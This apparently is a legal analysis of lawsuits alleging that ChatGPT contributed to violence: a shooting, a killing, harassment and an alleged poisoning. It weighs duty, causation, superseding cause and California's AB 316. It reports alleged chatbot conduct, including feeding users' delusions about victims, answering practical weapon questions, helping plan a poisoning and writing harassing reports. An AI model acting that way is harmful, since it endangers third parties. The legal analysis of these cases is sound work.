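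OpenAI can reasonably answer that most alarming conversations don't lead to violence. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that pressing AI companies to report more users would draw many innocent people into encounters with the police. To use invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users and one in 10 million, or 80 people, is planning a killing. Suppose also that a very good filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 innocent users. It would flag 72 planners and about 8,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 reports would be right.

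These numbers are a good argument against automatically reporting every flagged user to the police. They are a weaker argument against having an employee read the flagged conversations, and an even weaker one against refusing to answer a dangerous question, since a refusal does very little harm to an innocent person. A court could require some of these precautions without requiring all of them.

On 26 August 2025, eight days after the second alleged poisoning, OpenAI said in a post that it routed users who were planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could ban them or refer imminent threats to law enforcement. Gates will want to know whether the team existed in July and whether it saw his wife's account. Nothing suggests that she was one of the ten users Askins mentions.

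### Causation and the user's crime

ChatGPT's contribution has to be more than remote or trivial to be a substantial factor. A chatbot can contribute by strengthening a person's motive or by supplying the means. The Adams estate relies on the motive theory, the Florida State plaintiffs rely mostly on the means theory, and Gates alleges both.

OpenAI's argument that the information was public is about causation. A user *could* have learned the same thing elsewhere, but the legal question is whether he *would* have. A student probably knows when his student union is busy, so ChatGPT's answer about that may have changed nothing. By Joshi's own account, the gun that ChatGPT had just explained to Ikner failed to fire, so that explanation led to no injuries. But she says ChatGPT had discussed the other gun too. Askins claims that Ikner couldn't have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. She doesn't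 need to prove that much, and it is hard to believe, since people committed school shootings long before chatbots existed.

Gates's causation argument is strongest where his allegations are most serious, because a plan tailored to one household would be harder to find elsewhere than a fact about a plant. Showing that a reply broke the Model Spec would not prove that it caused harm. The praise for the autopsy question probably broke a rule but taught Cheryl Gates nothing. Telling her that oleander is poisonous would have complied with the Spec and might still have been useful to a poisoner. Gates has to show that a reply he can fault also contributed to his illness.

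OpenAI will also argue that the crime was a superseding cause. In California the defendant has to prove this defense, so OpenAI must show that it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act.

In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), three drunk young men started a bulldozer that a construction company had left unlocked. They couldn't stop it, so they abandoned it, and it crashed through a house and injured the people inside. The California Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to guard against that kind of meddling. The same reasoning applies to superseding cause, because if a company should have taken a precaution against misuse, that misuse can't excuse its failure to do so.

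The Spec helps Gates here as evidence that OpenAI foresaw violent users, although OpenAI may define the type of act more narrowly, as a poisoning by someone who posed as the victim. *Modisette* also shows that foreseeability may not be enough. It is well known that people use their phones while driving, but the court still thought Apple's connection to the crash was too remote.

This defense looks weaker in the Adams case. If ChatGPT helped convince Soelberg that his mother was his enemy, the killing was partly a product of the alleged defect. A calm, deliberate poisoning would be more Cheryl Gates's own decision, and her husband would need to show from the logs that ChatGPT had a real part in that decision.

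### AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that other people were at fault. OpenAI could therefore still make every argument it has made about users' crimes.

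Gates may not get even that limited help, because California presumes that a new statute isn't retroactive unless the legislature says so, and the legislature didn't say so for AB 316. Gates could argue that AB 316 only governs what a defendant may say at trial, and that his trial will take place after the law took effect. OpenAI could answer with *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let an injured construction worker use a new law that made safety regulations available as evidence of negligence. He had been hurt before that law took effect, and the court reasoned that applying it would have changed the legal consequences of what the defendant had already done.

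AB 316 therefore probably doesn't apply to the alleged poisonings of July and August 2025. Doe has a better argument that it applies to the last threats against her, in January 2026. This may not matter much, because an AI developer probably didn't have the defense that its AI acted on its own before 2026 either, just as a carmaker could never escape liability by saying that the brakes failed by themselves. It is unconfirmed whether any court has ruled on this.

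### How Gates compares

| | Adams | Florida State | Doe | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent | No talk of killing in the public chats | Many warning signs, but no announced plan in the reported messages | Harassment, later threats | Said she feared poisoning; allegedly planned one |
| ChatGPT's alleged contribution | Fed delusions about the victim | Answered practical questions | Fed delusions and wrote the reports he sent out | Fed suspicions, then helped with a plan |
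| OpenAI's knowledge | Unknown | OpenAI says it could not have known | Flagged the account, restored it and received the victim's complaint | Banned the user at an unknown date |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | No | Yes, and she contacted OpenAI | Yes, but described as the attacker |
| Proof of injury | A death | Deaths and gunshot wounds | Messages, threats and an arrest | Disputed |

Doe has the best argument on duty, because the victim and the user were both named and OpenAI had an easy remedy. The Florida State plaintiffs have a harder time establishing a duty to warn, but they can quote the messages. Gates makes the most serious allegation about what ChatGPT wrote, but he is the only one of these plaintiffs who may struggle to prove that the user did anything to him, because medical and physical evidence is missing.

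The date of the ban could affect which case his most resembles. If OpenAI flagged his wife's account before 12 July 2025 and left it open, he can use Doe's argument, though he would still have to show that the messages OpenAI saw indicated that she was the danger. If OpenAI first looked at the account after the police contacted the company, his case is closer to Joshi's.
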